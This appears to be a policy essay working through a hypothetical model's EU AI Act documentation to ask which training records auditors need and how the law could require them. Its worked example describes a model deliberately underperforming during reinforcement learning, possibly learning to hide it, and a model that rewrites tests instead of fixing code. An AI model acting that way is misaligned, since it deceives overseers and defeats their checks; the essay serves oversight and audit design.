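- **The step size at each checkpoint**, for TracIn. It matters less than one might expect, because Garima and colleagues got similar results when they gave all checkpoints equal weight.

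## One model's documentation set against the three audits

The three audits need many of the same files, so a single worked example can show how far a provider's documentation goes towards each. Suppose a company that has signed the whole Code releases a dense language model with 2.7 × 10^11 parameters, after training it on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. The usual rule gives

6 × 2.7 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

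The token count and compute are the sample figures that Oliver and Bommasani give in the Model Documentation Form. The Form's sample parameter count, 7.3 × 10^10, is inconsistent with those figures, so the invented model has more parameters.

### The completed file

In the AI Office's version of the Form, the main entries on training might read as follows:

- Training process: random initial weights, then next-token prediction in one pass over web pages and code, with licensed books added in the last tenth. Supervised fine-tuning follows, including 10^9 tokens of programming demonstrations, and then reinforcement learning on programming problems and human preferences.
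- Reasons for key choices: the books came late because carefully edited text seemed to help most near the end.
- Data: text from web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties and synthetic data, 1.5 × 10^13 tokens in all. An older model from the same company wrote the programming demonstrations.
- Computation: 90 days by the clock, 6 × 10^5 H100 days, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Energy: 1.4 × 10^4 megawatt-hours, estimated at one kilowatt per chip.

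This is more informative than the Form's sample description. Because the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the provider also holds the documents for models with systemic risk. They include the results of a test for deliberate underperformance, which the provider ran before reinforcement learning, halfway through it and at the end. The rates were 1, 7 and 1 per cent.

### What two significant figures hide

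The compute entry covers everything from 2.35 to 2.45 × 10^25 FLOP, a range 10^24 FLOP wide. The token entry covers everything from 1.45 to 1.55 × 10^13, a range of 10^12 tokens. Fine-tuning on the programming demonstrations took

6 × 2.7 × 10^11 × 10^9 ≈ 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP,

or one part in 15,000 of the total. Both entries would be the same if the provider had skipped this stage. Starting from the unrounded 2.43 × 10^25, the provider could also add 123 more stages of the same size before the compute entry changed to 2.5 × 10^25, and nearly 500 before the token entry changed.

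Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token, because the model first has to generate the text. If generation takes two operations per parameter per token and training takes six, the provider could add about 9 × 10^10 tokens of rollouts without changing the compute entry. That is about nine million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, probably enough to teach a model a good deal.

The Form requires at least two significant figures, so a provider could write 2.43001 × 10^25. The extra digits would mean little, because the permitted error of 30 per cent is as large as the compute used in 4,500 of these fine-tuning stages. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) expects providers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty of their estimate, so an official should at least be able to see how imprecise the figure is.

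### What the figures can expose

The same entries are more useful for catching large errors. At the peak speed and 50 per cent utilisation the Commission assumes, one H100 performs about 4.3 × 10^19 operations a day, so 6 × 10^5 H100 days give 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Allowing for rounding in both entries, the chips ran at 42 to 52 per cent of their peak speed, which is plausible. A study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discusses using such agreement between two methods to verify reported compute.

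If the provider had reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below the systemic-risk threshold, the model's size and token count would still give 2.4 × 10^25, and the hardware days would imply that the chips ran at 18 per cent utilisation. To make the file consistent, the provider would have to cut the reported tokens to about 5.6 × 10^12 and the H100 days to about 2 × 10^5, and reduce the energy figure to match. Erben and colleagues also discuss whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters, either of which might expose a provider that had falsified all the entries together.

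Smaller omissions would go unnoticed. A provider whose chips ran at 50 per cent utilisation could leave out 30 per cent of the tokens and compute, report the hardware days accurately and still show a utilisation of 35 per cent, which an official might attribute to faulty machines.

The check also depends on the architecture. The Form asks for the total number of parameters, but some models use only a fraction of them for each token. If that fraction were a tenth, the expected compute would be 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. An official would know the fraction only if the provider had mentioned it in its 100 words on the model's design. The energy entry doesn't help, because the provider calculated it from the hardware days.

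### When the books came in

An auditor of the claimed run wants to know whether the licensed books entered only in the last tenth of pretraining. The file includes this claim, which is useful because a provider might have written only "web pages, code and books". But the numbers in the file can't confirm the claim, because they would all be the same if the provider had spread the books evenly over the run.

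The Form offers one indirect clue to when the provider used the books. For data from third parties, the provider describes how it obtained the rights, unless the public summary of the training content already explains this. The last tenth of a 90-day run is roughly the last nine days. If the publisher signed the licence on day 75, the provider had no licence to use the books before then, but a licence signed a year before the run wouldn't help narrow down when the provider used them.

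Measure 1.3 of the Transparency Chapter commits signatories to controlling the documented information for quality and integrity, and to protecting it from unintended alterations. Somebody at the company should therefore have checked the sentence about the books against a source, presumably a configuration file or a data log. An official can ask what that source was and whether it still exists. But to test the claim by repeating parts of the run, the auditor needs the ordered data and the training states, and the provider may have deleted both.

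### Underperformance that came and went

The rates of 1, 7 and 1 per cent are a good starting point for the auditor of post-training. The provider reports them under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, because the Form has no field for them. Measure 7.3 of the Chapter also requires the Model Report to explain how evaluation scores compare across versions of the model. If the provider treats the halfway checkpoint as a version, the AI Office will receive the figures showing the rise and fall without having to request them.

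If staff responded to the 7 per cent by adding 20,000 examples of honest effort, that training would be a safety mitigation, so the provider would describe it in detail and record the decision. Measure 7.3 also requires a description of each mitigation's limitations. Its example of a limitation is that training on instances of bad behaviour can make later ones harder to identify, which is very close to the auditor's worry.

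The auditor could learn from these documents that the model underperformed at one point, what the staff did about it, and that they knew the repair might have hidden the problem. This is more than most outsiders know about any commercial training run. The documents don't show whether the goal behind the underperformance disappeared or the model merely became better at hiding it. To find out, the auditor would have to question the halfway checkpoint, read its raw reasoning and look at the rollouts that earned reward. The provider was free to delete the checkpoint once it finished assessing the result.

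### A coding fault with no known source

Some months after release, users notice that the model sometimes changes a program's tests instead of fixing the program. The auditor suspects the billion tokens of programming demonstrations, because the Form states that an older model wrote them. If the older model is still available, the auditor can test it for the same fault. A positive result would support the suspicion but not prove it, since reinforcement learning on programming problems could also have taught the newer model to tamper with tests.

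A direct test would be to retrain from the checkpoint saved before fine-tuning, without the suspect demonstrations. Repeating the stage takes about 38 H100 days, so 64 chips could finish in roughly 14 hours. The later reinforcement learning might take longer to repeat, but the auditor could first check whether the fault was already present after fine-tuning. The missing materials are also small. The checkpoint takes up 540 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a billion tokens of text take up about 4 gigabytes. If the provider has deleted them, nothing in the documentation can replace them.

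### The records side by side

In the two legal columns below, "partly" means the provider must describe or identify the record, test it, or give limited access to it. In the audit columns, it means the auditor needs only some of the record, or needs the record only for some questions.

| Record | Required by Annex XI or the Form | Required by the Safety and Security Chapter | Needed to check the claimed run | Needed to look for misaligned goals | Needed to trace a behaviour to data |
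|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Partly: parameter count and, where available, a hash | Partly: access for evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate weights | No | Partly: tests at trigger points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimiser state | No | No | Yes | No | Partly: to replay part of a stage |
| Data contents | Partly: a description | Partly: relevant data for evaluators, checks for tampering | Yes | Partly: post-training data | Partly: the suspected stage |
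| Data order | Partly: the main stages | No | Yes | Partly: the step of each rollout | Partly: to date a behaviour within a stage |
| Seeds and configuration | Partly: key design choices | Partly: a high-level training method | Yes | Partly: reinforcement learning settings | Partly: settings for retraining |
| Reinforcement learning environments and rollouts | Partly: what the model is designed to optimise for | No: samples come from evaluations only | Partly: if the check extends to this stage | Yes | Partly: if this stage is under suspicion |
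| Decision log | Partly: reasons for key design choices | Partly: key decisions about systemic risk | Partly: skipped batches and restarts | Yes | Partly: branches and merges |

The legal columns contain no plain "yes". Some gaps would take almost no effort to close, since the seeds and configuration fit into a few small files. If software shuffled the data from a recorded seed, an auditor with the data and code can regenerate the order. All three audits also need intermediate weights, which are harder to provide because each copy is large and valuable.

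### Why the rules might ask for more

The main argument for keeping checkpoints is that nobody can recreate a deleted one. If the provider lost the checkpoint from halfway through pretraining, repeating the first half would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 280,000 H100-days, and would probably produce a noticeably different model.

The access powers in the European Commission's implementing regulation are less useful without the records, because officials can't inspect a checkpoint the provider no longer has. By the time they have a reason to ask about the coding fault, the model has been on sale for months. A duty that starts only when officials make a request comes too late to preserve the material that disappears first.

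The Code offers some support in principle, because its signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. Hidden goals are such a risk. Under the same preamble, the detail of documentation should be proportionate to the risk, so the argument is much stronger for a model of this size than for one just above 10^23 FLOP.

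### Why they might not

The documentation serves different purposes from the audits. The European Commission says it informs the authorities and helps companies that build on a model understand its capabilities and limits. A company building a recruitment tool, for example, doesn't need the optimiser state from step 40,000. This is a fair reason to leave the Form unchanged for ordinary models, but a weaker one for models with systemic risk, whose providers must already assess how the risks arise.

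Secrecy is a more serious concern. Article 78 protects the confidentiality of information that the authorities obtain under Article 53, including trade secrets, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. But if one company's training records enter the Commission's file on a rival, the rival's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read them unredacted under strict terms. The Commission can refuse in exceptional circumstances. A duty to keep records doesn't create this exposure by itself, because the records stay with the company until somebody asks for them. The Commission could also inspect some of them on the company's own machines.

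Archived checkpoints could be stolen even if nobody ever asks to see them. The Code expects signatories to guard against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Training the example model cost about €28 million in computing alone, at an assumed €2 per chip-hour, so stealing a late checkpoint would cost such a group far less than training a similar model. But archived weights are somewhat easier to protect than weights in daily use, because they can stay encrypted and offline.

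Training data often contain personal information, which the General Data Protection Regulation generally allows companies to keep only as long as their purpose for using it requires. The AI Act doesn't affect that regulation, subject to two articles of the Act, according to the 2026 amending package as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A clear legal duty to preserve training data could provide a purpose for keeping the data, but a company that archived everything voluntarily would have a weaker legal justification. If the company also had to erase unlawfully collected data, an auditor couldn't exactly repeat the training batches that contained them.

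Storage cost depends almost entirely on how much the provider keeps. A full training state for this model takes about 3.8 terabytes. At an assumed price of €10 per terabyte per month, storing 1,000 states for ten years would cost about €4.5 million, or a sixth of the run's computing cost. Storing twenty checkpoints without the optimiser state over the same period would cost about €13,000. Backups and security would add to both figures, but cost is a poor argument against keeping a few checkpoints.

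Finally, the audits are immature. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members would have to keep the records, describes the field of outside assessors as young, with few qualified organisations and no technical standards for capability evaluations. In its guidelines, the Commission also acknowledges that external evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first, and promises to take this into account in enforcement. This is a good reason not to make a model's release depend on passing one of these audits, but a weaker reason not to keep records, since a better method in 2029 will need records from runs in 2027. However, nobody knows exactly which records that method will need, so a detailed list of what to keep might include the wrong ones.

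### Smaller demands

A legislator could require more than the present Form without requiring an archive of the whole run. The smallest addition would be a hash of each batch and checkpoint. If the example run had 500,000 batches, a 32-byte hash for each would take 16 megabytes, and the checkpoint hashes would add almost nothing. The provider could lodge the first hashes when it notifies the Commission that the model will cross the threshold, which it must do within two weeks of knowing this. Erben and colleagues discuss having companies notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining, which would be early enough to fix a seed before the run. But hashes wouldn't stop the provider from deleting the files.

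A few well-chosen checkpoints would be more useful. One from 90 per cent of the way through pretraining would help a lot in answering the question about the books. The auditor could run a memorisation test on it, with similar books that the provider never used as the baseline. Measuring the loss on 100 million tokens would take one H100 little more than a day. If the checkpoint predicts the licensed books clearly better than the baseline books, the model had probably trained on them before the last tenth of pretraining began. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the model hadn't yet trained on them, because it might have trained on some of them early and forgotten them.

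Checkpoints saved at stage boundaries would serve the tracing audit in the same way, if the company also kept the post-training data. These checkpoints would often miss a goal that is visible only briefly during reinforcement learning. A rule that signatories keep every checkpoint they test under Measure 1.2 would help, because it would preserve the model whose score had jumped to 7 per cent. Ten such checkpoints take up 5.4 terabytes. A company might test less often to store less, so the rule would need to set a minimum number of tests.

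Decision logs reveal the most for the effort they take. Apollo Research thinks developers could probably agree on a common format. The Code already requires signatories to date and explain every update to their safety framework and Model Report, so a similar log for training would be familiar to them. It would still be the provider's own account, and Apollo Research warns that developers have an incentive to understate how often they intervened.

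For a model with systemic risk, the stage boundaries, the tested checkpoints, the post-training data and a dated log seem a reasonable combination. With these, an auditor could do useful work on all three questions about the example model at a small fraction of the cost of training it, but couldn't verify the whole run.

### How the requirement could change

The Act gives the Commission two powers to adopt delegated acts on the documentation. Article 53(5), in the Commission's published copy, covers methods of measurement and calculation, in particular for compute and energy, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The Commission could use it to settle how providers count repeated tokens, or to require tighter estimates than the present 30 per cent. Erben and colleagues describe a need for standardised methods of estimating compute, and this power is well suited to setting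 them. The requirement that documentation be verifiable might even justify making providers keep the hardware logs behind a total. Using it to make them keep checkpoints would be a stretch, because counting operations doesn't require checkpoints.

Article 53(6) is broader, since it lets the Commission amend Annex XI "in light of evolving technological developments". A list of checkpoints with their hashes, a description of the data order and a decision log would fit easily into the annex, because they are all information. The Commission could put them in Section 2, so that they applied only to models with systemic risk. Weights and training data fit less well, because the annex lists what documentation must contain, and most people would not consider 540 gigabytes of weights to be documentation. The EU treaties also allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential elements of a law,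 so a provider could argue in court that a large new storage duty goes beyond that.

The EU AI Act's *Chapter XI* requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before adopting a delegated act. Under *Article 97*, the Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If the Commission notified them on 1 March 2027, the act could enter into force around 1 June, around 1 September with an extension, or earlier if both said they wouldn't object. Either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time, but acts already in force remain valid.

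Revising the Code would avoid this procedure, and a code can go into more technical detail than an annex. A rule on tested checkpoints would fit naturally in Measure 1.2, and a fuller decision log in Measure 10.1. But the revision would bind only companies that accepted it, and a company that disliked the new commitments could leave the Code. The AI Office may be able to take a smaller step without changing the text. Signatories accept that the Safety and Security Chapter must be read in accordance with any AI Office guidance, so it could explain, for instance, that "key decisions" include returning to an earlier checkpoint after a worrying test result.

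The Commission can also revise its general guidelines, and it invites researchers and civil society to contribute. It could state in them that the "other relevant details related to the training" in the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* (2024) include the order of the main datasets and a list of surviving checkpoints. This would influence what companies write, but it wouldn't require them to keep anything more.

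A harmonised European standard could also define a common format for training records, specifying the hash function, the spacing of checkpoints and the fields of the decision log. Companies that followed it would be presumed to comply with the Act, but only as far as the standard covers duties the Act already imposes. A company that didn't want to keep checkpoints could choose another way to comply.

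Amending the Act is therefore the surest way to require all providers of models with systemic risk to preserve weights and data. Apollo Research urges policymakers to start working out how to implement outside assessments of training runs, but doesn't propose a legal route. Under any route, the duty would have to apply before a run began, because a provider can't save intermediate checkpoints after the run has finished.
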